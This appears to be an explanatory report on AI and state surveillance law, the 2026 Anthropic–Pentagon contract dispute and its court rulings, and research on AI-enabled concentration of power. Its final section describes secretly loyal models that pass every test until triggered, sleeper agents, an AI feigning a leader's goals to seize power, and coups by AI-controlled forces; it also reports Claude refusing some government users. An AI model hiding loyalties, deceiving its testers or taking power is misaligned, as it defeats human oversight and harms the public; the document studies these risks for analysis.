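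The court did not forbid face recognition in general, and it left open whether using it against serious crime would be proportionate. The ruling had little practical effect because Russia had ceased to be a party to the Convention the previous September.

The European Union has gone further by banning some uses of AI. Article 5 of its AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits certain kinds of social scoring and building face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. It also bans using only a person's profile or personality to predict whether they will commit a crime and, with some exceptions for police, using biometric data to infer race or political opinions. These rules bind public authorities as well as companies.

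The ban on live face recognition by police in public places has large exceptions. Police may use it to look for missing people and for specific victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to counter an imminent threat to life or a real threat of terrorism, or to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state must first pass a law allowing such uses, and each use normally needs advance approval from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency, police can begin without approval if they apply for it within 24 hours. The Act sets conditions on searching recorded footage afterwards but does not ban it. The difference may matter little to protesters, since police can identify them from footage the next day.

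The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public agency or a private company runs them. An intelligence service could therefore use a system that the Act bars the police from using. The Convention and national constitutions would still apply, but their prohibitions are less clear.

### Whether courts can keep pace

The optimistic view is that broad principles can cover technology that nobody foresaw. The Fourth Amendment predates phones, yet judges have applied it to wiretaps, heat sensors, GPS trackers and location databases. Kagan wrote in *Chatrie* that the database is new but the principle is not. Each ruling also makes the next one easier. *Carpenter* left police free to dispute whether the Fourth Amendment covers six days of data, and after *Chatrie* they can't dispute that it covers two hours. Courts can also prompt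 legislators to act. Congress passed a detailed wiretapping law in 1968, the year after *Katz*.

However, the rulings come late. The Supreme Court took 39 years to reverse its 1928 decision on wiretaps. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016 and more than 11,000 in 2020, but the Court did not rule until eleven months after the company had made such requests useless. Baltimore's surveillance planes had stopped flying by the time the appeals court ruled. The first decision to require a warrant for searching Section 702 data came 17 years after Congress created the programme, and language models have improved greatly in much less time than that.

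A late ruling does less harm when it covers a whole category. *Chatrie* also applies to the many other apps that store locations on company servers (NC Criminal Law gives Starbucks as an example), so it can still govern whatever replaces Google's database.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because judges can rule only on what reaches them. Chatrie could challenge the geofence search because the police had applied for a warrant and prosecutors had charged him. Someone an agency monitors with purchased data but never charges may never find out. In February 2013, the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by lawyers, journalists and human rights groups because they couldn't prove that the government was intercepting their communications. Snowden's disclosures began four months later. The surveillance court sees secret programmes, but it usually hears only from the government. Its March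 2026 approval of Section 702 was still unpublished in early December, although two senators had asked the government in the spring to release it within 15 days.

American law could avoid some of this blindness, as European judges have. In 2015, the European Court of Human Rights let a Russian publisher challenge the country's phone interception system without proof that anyone had listened to his calls. In *Glukhin*, the police had kept no record of using face recognition, but the court inferred its use from how quickly they had found Glukhin. American courts could accept similar inferences, or Congress could require agencies to notify people after an investigation ends.

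Even a successful challenge may change little for the person who brings it. The usual American remedy for an illegal search is to exclude the evidence from trial, but courts often admit it anyway under the good-faith exception. Exclusion also doesn't help people whom officials watch in order to intimidate them, as the FBI did with Martin Luther King, because there is no trial.

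## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over domestic surveillance

Courts usually judge surveillance after it has happened, but a company that supplies the software can object beforehand. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans. It also refused to allow their use in lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks a target without a human decision. The government responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from all federal work. Two courts have since ruled on that response and reached opposite results.

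### The contract and the ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, based on mostly undisputed emails and sworn statements. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers, and by January 2026 these allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms had included the two bans from the start, and the Pentagon still gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

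Both bans were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means to enforce its terms.

In autumn 2025, while the two sides were discussing GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and make Claude available "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. It argued that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

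Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that might sabotage government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

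The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for customer service. The government later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic.

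Anthropic received the formal designation on 4 March. That morning, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, had sent new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here".

### Why "lawful" was the crux

An "all lawful uses" clause rules out plainly illegal acts, such as wiretapping a critic without a warrant, but it adds no protection where the law doesn't address a practice. Suppose an intelligence office buys a year of phone location records from a data broker and asks a model to work out where each of a million Americans lives, works and spends the night, and which of them meet. Since the Supreme Court has not ruled on such purchases, government lawyers could call this lawful, and a supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses would have little ground to object. A ban on mass surveillance of Americans would prohibit the project.

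The clause would also leave it to the department's own lawyers, at least at first, to decide what is lawful. The NSA's bulk collection of phone records rested on a secret reading of the law, so a supplier with an "all lawful uses" contract at the time would presumably have heard only that the programme was legal.

The clause's meaning also changes with the law, even if no one renegotiates the contract. The *Chatrie* ruling on location data probably made it somewhat stricter in June 2026, and a new statute could loosen it.

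Anthropic's wording was also unclear, because American law has no settled definition of mass surveillance. Mapping a million people's lives clearly qualifies, and searching purchased records for one suspect clearly does not. But it is unclear whether the term covers an analyst checking 5,000 people who were near a bombing. The Pentagon had good reason to want to know beforehand whether Anthropic would object to such a search.

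### What other companies accepted

Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge* that OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". He was describing a competitor that had just gained from Anthropic's loss, so the remark is weak evidence of what OpenAI signed.

Hegseth's January order is better evidence of what the Pentagon wants from every supplier. It does not rule out extra promises, so a company could accept "all lawful uses" while announcing that the military won't use its models to spy on Americans. That promise would protect people only if it is in the contract and covers surveillance that the law allows. A promise against *illegal* surveillance would still let the military analyze the purchased location records.

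Some people at rival companies sided with Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities.

### What Anthropic won and lost in California

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two supply-chain laws. The California case covered the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the first law. On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that blocked all three. The injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent the Pentagon from switching to another supplier.

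On 27 August, Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, meaning a ruling without a trial, on nearly all its claims, including the most important, that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the terms without criticizing it publicly. Lin found that the history of the dispute contradicted this. The restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the disagreement reached the press. Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen.

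Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process by acting without first giving it a chance to respond. Anthropic could have corrected a basic error in the memo, which warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic can't reach a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. In court, the government stopped defending that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of the company as its only remaining argument.

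Under administrative law, Lin found that the designation was arbitrary and did not fit the statute, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She read this as covering covert attacks, not open disagreement about a contract. She also found that Hegseth had failed to properly consider less drastic measures, as the law requires, including the obvious option of no longer buying Claude. An article in Lawfare, a national security law publication, likewise argues that the government can drop a vendor without using extraordinary powers.

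Anthropic lost its claim that the president's order was *ultra vires*, or beyond his legal powers, and violated the separation of powers. It also lost some claims against agencies that had done nothing or had taken only interim steps. Its victory over the president's order therefore rests on the government's motive and the lack of notice, and does not establish that a president can never order agencies to drop a supplier.

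### What the D.C. Circuit decided

The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. That court has ruled against Anthropic twice. In an interim order on 8 April, it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering in military procurement during an active conflict.

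The final ruling came on 25 September, when a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's challenge two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse's summary, Henderson argued that Anthropic *did* meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. That would have been a reason to join the majority, so the summary probably omits a "not" by mistake.

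| | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviewed | The president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the first designation | The exclusion under the 2018 law |
| Who can pose a risk under the statute | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Due process | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |
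| Result | Anthropic won most claims | The government won |

The statutes' different wording explains part of the conflict. The 2018 law covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to deny or disrupt its use. It also lets an agency delay notice for urgent national security reasons. The majority pointed out that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, that Claude had refused government users more than once, and that the Pentagon could not be sure it would perform as needed. At oral argument in May, Katsas had worried that "the model is still unpredictable", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

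Unpredictability is a real problem for a military, but it is an odd reason to single out Anthropic. Most leading models refuse some requests, and the government had conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than its competitors. The one refusal described in Lin's ruling involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one. The refusals also had little to do with the surveillance ban, which existed only in the contract. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

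The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the same conversation, in which an Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. The D.C. Circuit majority saw this as part of a dispute that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin noted that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the operation, and that before the punishment Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

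### Where the appeals stand

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the panel's reading gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). By 20 November, the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will. That forecast is based on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

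In California, the government appealed the March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit to rule. Huamani reported in August that the government was expected to challenge Lin's final ruling as well.

While both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but it can't stop those contractors from using Claude for other customers. Meanwhile, the president's order to the rest of the government has no force.

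### Whether a supplier should set the limits

The government has a serious argument that does not depend on any claim of sabotage. Voters elect the president and Congress, Congress writes the laws that restrain the military, and courts enforce them, whereas Anthropic's executives are unelected. If they can forbid a lawful use of their product, so can the makers of satellites and spreadsheet software, and military policy would come to depend on companies' terms, which voters cannot change. A restriction might also hinder the military in an emergency. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans.

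The objection that an officer facing an incoming missile has no time to call Anthropic is strong against the weapons ban but much weaker against the surveillance ban. Mapping the lives of a million Americans takes planning, so officials would have time to call the company or ask a judge.

The appeal to democracy is also weaker for surveillance than for most military decisions. Voters can't judge a secret programme, and a practice can be lawful without any elected body having approved it. Congress has never voted on whether the Pentagon should use AI to analyse purchased records of the whole population. In 2024, the House voted to restrict the buying of such data.

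Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. But refusing to sell gave Anthropic little power to block them, because the Pentagon had many other vendors, as Hegseth himself told the company. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one of them. The accusation would be fairer if one company's model were far better than all the others, since the military would then have to accept that company's terms or fall behind. The six-month phase-out suggests that replacing Claude was at least inconvenient.

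Anthropic argues that a supplier may turn down work and say why. In its view, the customer can then go elsewhere, as Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but can't use state power to ruin the supplier. Anthropic warns in its rehearing petition that the panel's decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In the D.C. Circuit, fifteen outside briefs supported the company and one supported the government. Those supporting the company included one from the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) and others from 149 former judges and from retired senior officers.

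I find this argument convincing about speech, but it doesn't show that a company has a right to remain a supplier on its own terms. The freedom to refuse would also protect a company with worse principles. An AI developer friendly to a president could forbid auditors to use its model to investigate the president's allies, and it would be no more accountable to voters than Anthropic is. Anthropic's surveillance ban also covered only Americans.

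### How much a contract can protect

A bigger weakness of private limits is that a company can give them up in negotiations. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations and had discussed exceptions to the two it kept. It estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. Another company, or Anthropic under different management, might give in under much less financial pressure.

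The government can also replace the supplier. OpenAI's deal came within hours, and some capable models are free to download without a contract. One company's refusal therefore stops a surveillance programme only if every other capable supplier refuses too. Even an agreed ban would have been hard to enforce, because Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon was doing with Claude and would have had to rely on the department's honesty or on a leak.

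A refusal can still cause delay and make a demand public. Few people outside the Pentagon would have heard about the "all lawful uses" clause if Anthropic had quietly accepted it. In this respect, a company that refuses resembles the insiders who exposed earlier surveillance programmes.

The ruling on speech may matter more to the public than what happens to Anthropic's contract. If both decisions stand, a company that rejects the Pentagon's terms can lose its military business, but the government can't order its other agencies and contractors to shun the company for explaining its reasons. Many companies would still keep quiet to protect a large contract.

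### What the courts did not decide

Neither court ruled on whether the Constitution allows the government to conduct mass surveillance with AI. Anthropic's constitutional claims concerned its own speech, its right to notice and the limits of the president's power. It made no Fourth Amendment claim, and nobody in either case alleged that the Pentagon had used Claude to spy on them. The judges also did not need to decide whether the Pentagon planned such surveillance. The Pentagon's insistence on being free to conduct it does not prove that it planned to, but is a reason to ask whether it did.

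Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still buy Americans' location records and analyse them with another company's model, unless Congress or a court forbade it.

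## Why some researchers count concentrated state power as a catastrophic risk

If the Pentagon used AI to map the lives of millions of Americans, a later Congress or court could still end the programme. Some researchers fear the worse prospect of a government that nobody can ever correct or remove, because AI does the work that used to require people's cooperation. Their argument grew out of the older question of why the worst governments of the twentieth century ended or softened as soon as they did.

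### How totalitarian regimes ended

The economist Bryan Caplan distinguishes authoritarian from totalitarian governments in "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Authoritarian governments mostly want to stay in power, whereas totalitarian ones try to remake human nature by controlling the economy, the media and daily life. By Caplan's count, totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, including 30 million who starved in Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward. Yet Nazi Germany lasted less than thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China killed far fewer of their own people after Stalin and Mao died.

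Caplan argues that these regimes could have lasted much longer. Failure did not bring them down. Stalin and Mao were very secure while they were starving millions, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and fell only because he lost a war. In the Soviet Union and China, the weak point was succession, because new leaders made reforms. Nikita Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping gave farming back to private hands in all but name, and Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control.

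These men rose through parties that were supposed to exclude them. Caplan argues that senior officials knew more than anyone about life abroad, saw that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can prevent this by isolating itself, as North Korea has, but then it stops learning from others and eventually becomes weak enough to conquer. A regime that ruled the whole world would face neither problem, so Caplan considers world government the main political danger. He sees the main technological danger as anything that solves the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose secret sceptics in the party, or medicine that keeps a dictator alive indefinitely.

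Caplan concedes that the argument rests on very few cases. The Soviet bloc's regimes collapsed together, so they count as roughly one observation. The claim that the Soviet leadership should have considered only hardliners in 1985 also relies on hindsight. Gorbachev's colleagues could hardly have been sure what he intended if historians still disagree about it.

### Why permanence matters more than cruelty

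In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "unrecoverable dystopia" for a world in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form". He puts this outcome in the same category as human extinction because both destroy nearly all of humanity's chances of a better future. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he gives the example of a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

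Ord fears lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes extremely hard to reverse. *What is lock-in* quotes one definition, which requires that some feature of the world will very probably persist for a very long time. Cruelty alone doesn't make a regime a catastrophic risk in this sense. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, but then lost power, and the survivors could begin to rebuild.

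The length of a brutal regime's rule can affect total suffering more than its degree of cruelty. Suppose a regime has a 4 percent chance of falling each year, so that it lasts 25 years on average. Doubling its cruelty would double the suffering it causes, but cutting its chance of falling to 0.1 percent a year would extend its average life to 1,000 years and cause forty times as much suffering at the same level of cruelty.

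Lock-in is a much higher standard still. To have a 90 percent chance of surviving for 1,000 years, a regime would need to keep its annual risk of collapse at about one in 10,000. It would have to block almost every way governments have ever lost power.

In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the researcher Rose Hadshar argues that AI could block several of them. The table combines Hadshar's points with Caplan's history and adds one case of a successful strike.

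| What has ended or weakened such regimes | Example | How AI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign conquest | Nazi Germany in 1945 | A country far ahead in AI has no rival able to defeat it |
| A successor with different aims | Khrushchev, Deng and Gorbachev | AI systems go on pursuing the dead leader's goals |
| Officials who see that freer countries do better | Soviet party elites | AI systems replace the officials, or no freer country remains |
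| Strikes | Poland in 1980, when strikers won an independent trade union | Machines do the work, so strikers have nothing to withhold |

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, similarly list foreign intervention, ageing and death among the past sources of instability.

The row on succession is the most speculative. A computer can store a leader's instructions forever, but someone or something still has to apply them to situations the leader never imagined, and small differences in interpretation could add up over centuries. The leader also has to trust the AI, which might only pretend to share the leader's goals, help the leader take power, and then take it for itself. Although this risk should not reassure anyone else, it gives a would-be dictator a reason to hesitate.

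A regime can be a catastrophe without meeting Ord's standard. An EA Forum article on totalitarianism counts it as a global catastrophic risk because of its scale, and as an existential risk only if a regime could become both global and stable. A dictatorship that lasted for centuries in one large country would ruin billions of lives even if the rest of the world stayed free.

### AI loyal to one leader

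The most detailed account of how AI could help someone seize power is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In an AI-enabled coup, AI systems do work that once needed many willing people. The three researchers focus on AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They considered such systems far beyond what existed at the time but plausible within five to ten years.

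These researchers start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out decisions, and workers to keep the economy going. Mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI systems trained to obey one person replaced all these people, this protection would disappear.

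A coup can happen even if nobody planned it at the outset. In one scenario researchers describe, a country in a tense standoff with a rival buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state is commander-in-chief and reasonably asks that the robots follow orders from the top. The developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state, but in the rush to deploy them, nobody decides which takes priority. Years later, the head of state gives an illegal order and the robots carry it out.

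In a civilian version, a popular president installs AI throughout the executive branch and has it put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign in protest, but the courts allow the arrangement. The president can then use powers that earlier governments held but lacked the staff to exercise fully, for example by prosecuting opponents for minor offences that officials normally ignore.

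Automating a small part of an army might be enough to carry out a coup. According to 80,000 Hours, 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such groups win by convincing everyone else that resistance is pointless. But these examples come from states with weak institutions, and officers in a country with a long democratic tradition would be much less ready to believe that a few robots outside parliament had made resistance pointless.

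A common objection is that institutions adopt technology slowly, however capable it becomes. A survey of AI researchers cited by 80,000 Hours offers some support. The combined forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the full automation of human jobs at 2116. Part of this gap probably comes from how respondents understood the two questions, and AI has advanced a lot since then. Still, the survey suggests that experts expect a long delay between a capability and its use.

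Armies may adopt AI faster than most employers, because an army that falls behind a rival could lose a war. 80,000 Hours cites forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus who gave a 30 percent chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. Slow adoption would give legislators time to decide whom military AI must obey. That time would not help if they left the question open, because a flawed chain of command is as dangerous after twenty years of gradual deployment as after two.

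### Ten officials and one model

To see how much protection human refusal provides, suppose an unlawful order needs ten officials to carry it out, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of refusing. The order goes through only if all ten comply, which happens 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). Now suppose ten copies of one AI model replace the officials, and the model also has a 10 percent chance of refusing. Because the copies are identical, they all refuse or all comply, so the order goes through 90 percent of the time.

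The model is no more obedient than any one official, so the difference comes entirely from having one decision instead of ten, as the other cases in the table illustrate.

| Who has to carry out the order | Chance that it goes through |
|---|---|
| Ten officials who decide independently | 35% |
| Five officials and five copies of one model | 53% |
| Three officials who decide independently | 73% |
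| Five copies each of two unrelated models | 81% |
| Ten copies of one model | 90% |

Assuming that officials decide independently overstates the chance that at least one will refuse. People in one office share a culture, watch what their colleagues do and fear the same boss. Suppose each official refuses 2 percent of the time in an obedient agency and 18 percent of the time in a more principled one, and that the two kinds are equally common. The average refusal rate is still 10 percent, but the order now goes through 48 percent of the time. The FBI was evidently an obedient agency in the period the Church Committee investigated.

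In practice, copies of a model may also see different parts of the task and respond differently, which would bring their result closer to the officials'. But a leader could exploit their partial views by dividing the order into steps that look harmless on their own.

The result depends even more on how often the model refuses. A single model that refuses 65 percent of unlawful orders protects as well as the ten independent officials. The best models in Hall's tests resisted about 91 percent of authoritarian requests, so on these assumptions they would let through about 9 percent of unlawful orders, compared with 35 percent for the officials. AI could therefore strengthen this check on power if the leader can't retrain the model, reword the order or switch to a more obedient system.

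The calculation also assumes that one refusal stops the order. But a leader can replace whoever refuses, and would need to ask only about eleven people, on average, to find ten willing ones. In October 1973, President Richard Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than obey. The next official in line carried out the order, but the departures caused a public outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency. When an AI model refuses an order, no one resigns, and the public may never hear about it.

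### Secret loyalties

An AI system could also have a loyalty that its owner doesn't know about. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider the head of a leading AI company the person most likely to arrange this. In their scenario, the chief executive replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that follow instructions, and tells them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model does the same to its successors. Eventually the armed forces buy one of the successors, or use it to design their drones and communications. The successor behaves perfectly in every test until the chief executive orders it to take over.

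Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models trained to hide a goal until a trigger appears. But in April 2025, such deception was basic and easy to detect, and creating it took a lot of technical work that colleagues would probably notice. The scenario therefore depends on AI taking over most AI research, leaving few human colleagues to notice.

Detection will improve as well. Secret loyalties may require unusual training data that an auditor could find, and rival companies' models could check one another's work. The three researchers reply that auditors may not get access to the data, and that a company with a large lead might be the only one able to examine its own models. Both obstacles depend more on institutions than on technology, so governments have some control over how serious the danger becomes.

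In this scenario, a private person ends up controlling the state. Rules that restrain only officials would do little to prevent this, though they would make the government less useful to that person.

### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

Someone who doesn't control any government or military AI might still seize power by having much better AI than everyone else. Forethought describes several ways to do this. A small group could hack into the military's robots, disabling some and taking control of others. A company with automated factories could secretly build an army of small drones, since there would be no workers to notice and report it. Officers plotting an ordinary coup could hack the AI adviser that the rest of the army relies on and have it tell every commander at once that the coup has already succeeded.

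A head of state might be able to concentrate power without using force. With exclusive use of the best AI for political strategy, persuasion and legal analysis, a president could win elections by huge margins, find loopholes in the constitution and remove checks on the presidency one at a time. The report leaves open how much better than people AI will become at politics. There may be a low limit to how persuasive AI can be, because voters are used to ignoring political messages.

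In 2025, researchers at Forethought noted that AI companies were using new models internally months before releasing them and had no obligation to disclose what those models could do. So legislators, auditors and journalists tend to judge the technology by weaker systems than the ones companies are using.

A delay between developing an AI model and releasing it matters more if progress speeds up. If AI capability, by some measure, doubled every year, a developer with a four-month head start would have systems about 1.3 times as capable as the public's. If it doubled every month, they would be 16 times as capable. Companies also have good reasons to hold back a model that could help people build weapons or break into computers. Keeping it private protects the public from criminals but leaves a few executives and officials with sole use of it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want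 trusted outsiders to have access to such models or to monitor how insiders use them.

Rivalry could prevent any one group from getting far ahead. In 2008, Caplan discussed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a country might use an AI breakthrough to subjugate the world. Caplan found it highly implausible that the discoverer could keep a monopoly for long enough, given modern communications. The AI industry has so far looked more like Caplan's prediction, and Hall's tests alone covered models from nine developers in two countries.

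Three things could weaken this protection. Training costs are rising, which may drive out smaller companies. A government could merge the leading developers into a single national project, as a US congressional commission has proposed. And the first developer to automate AI research might set off an intelligence explosion, improving its systems so fast that its rivals never catch up. Nobody knows whether this will happen. If it doesn't, rivals are likely to remain close enough to detect and resist most of these plots.

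Competition between closely matched AI companies doesn't protect citizens from their own government if it can commandeer all of the companies. When the Pentagon demanded AI "for all lawful uses", competition made the demand easier to enforce because another company was ready to replace Anthropic.

### Losing power without a coup

Hadshar thinks power could also become concentrated gradually, without anyone breaking the law. One reason is that governments could lose their economic motive to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. They have that motive now because workers pay taxes and can strike or rebel, but they would lose it if AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes. Similarly, rulers who get their revenue from oil instead of taxpayers tend to become less accountable to their citizens.

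The other reason is that people may no longer understand what is happening well enough to object. 80,000 Hours suggests several causes, including secrecy, the speed of change, AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, and lobbying tailored to each legislator. This is the least studied part of the argument, and Hadshar presents it tentatively.

In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described how the United States might look afterwards. Elections continue, but parties use biased AI systems to help choose the candidates. Nobody has a job, so people vote for whoever promises the largest payments, and they are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of people decide foreign policy, investment and what the public hears.

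Hadshar added that if AI stopped improving at that point, she would worry about moderate concentration of power but not the extreme kind. Her argument therefore depends on AI becoming able to do nearly all human work. No company is now close to the dominance she describes. Walmart, which has the largest revenue of any company, has revenue equal to about 0.6 percent of the world's economic output.

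Voters would have time to respond to a gradual change. As long as they still controlled the government, they could tax AI companies, break them up or elect people who would. But their bargaining power might fade before they felt any need to use it. I find this gradual loss of power more plausible than a robot coup, but it is harder to test because its early stages would look like ordinary lobbying and inequality.

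AI could also give citizens more power. 80,000 Hours notes that it might make government more transparent and help large groups of people work out what they want. A journalist could search a million pages of released records in an afternoon, and a public defender could check every plate-reader query in a case. Critics of George Orwell's *1984* point out that photocopiers and fax machines helped people behind the Iron Curtain learn about the outside world and organise.

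Even with equal access to AI, the state would have more power than citizens because it also has police, prisons and databases that citizens can't search. A model that reads messages is of little use to someone who has no right to see the government's messages. Whether AI helps courts and journalists more than it helps officials will depend heavily on disclosure laws, and much less on which side has the better model.

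### What surveillance contributes

Surveillance is more useful for keeping power than for seizing it. A coup depends on controlling soldiers, weapons or the chain of command, and reading people's messages provides none of these. Once in power, a regime has to keep its opponents from organising. Surveillance helps it find and arrest the likely organisers early, as Xu's work on China suggests.

Caplan disagrees that this would make much difference. He thinks better surveillance would make it easier to root out dissent but is "unlikely to make totalitarianism last ...". After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its population in fear without AI by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The threat to the regime came from doubt among senior party members.

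Suppose popular revolt accounts for one percentage point of the regime's 4 percent annual chance of falling, while succession, splits among the leaders and foreign pressure account for the other three. Surveillance that prevented every revolt would then extend the regime's average life from 25 years to 33. That would be terrible for the people living under it, but nowhere near lock-in. The estimates from China point to a smaller effect, since they suggest that police face recognition reduces unrest without eliminating it.

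When Caplan wrote about cameras and microphones in 2008, a person still had to interpret most of what they recorded. He thought that brain scans might one day expose secret sceptics in a ruling party. Language models offer a cruder way to look for them, by searching years of an official's messages for signs of doubt and checking whom the official meets. If this worked, surveillance would reduce the regime's risks from succession and internal splits as well as from revolt.

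Software that screens officials for loyalty might not work very well, because ambitious officials would hide their opinions from it, as frightened citizens do. A leader who purged everyone it flagged would also lose many loyal and competent people. But the leader doesn't need certainty, because excluding anyone whose loyalty seems slightly doubtful from the top jobs could be enough to keep out the next Gorbachev, though it would make the government more mediocre.

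Surveillance adds most to the risk when combined with AI that is loyal to the regime. A regime that relies on human police has to worry that they will sympathise with the people they watch. If AI both finds the organisers and controls the force that detains them, a revolt has to succeed without surprise or defectors from the regime's forces.

### Doubts about how likely this is

Caplan, one of the few people to have put a number on the danger, gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years. That averages about half a percent per century. In Econlib (2008), he wrote that such a government is probably more likely than most people think.

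Caplan's overall estimate of 5 percent depends almost entirely on how many independent countries remain. It falls to 0.1 percent if their number doesn't decrease and rises to 25 percent if only one country is left. These figures are consistent only if he puts the chance of a single world state at 20 percent or less, because a quarter of anything higher would exceed 5 percent. Someone who expects AI to let one country dominate the rest should therefore arrive at a much higher estimate than Caplan's, and someone who expects many strong countries to survive, a much lower one.

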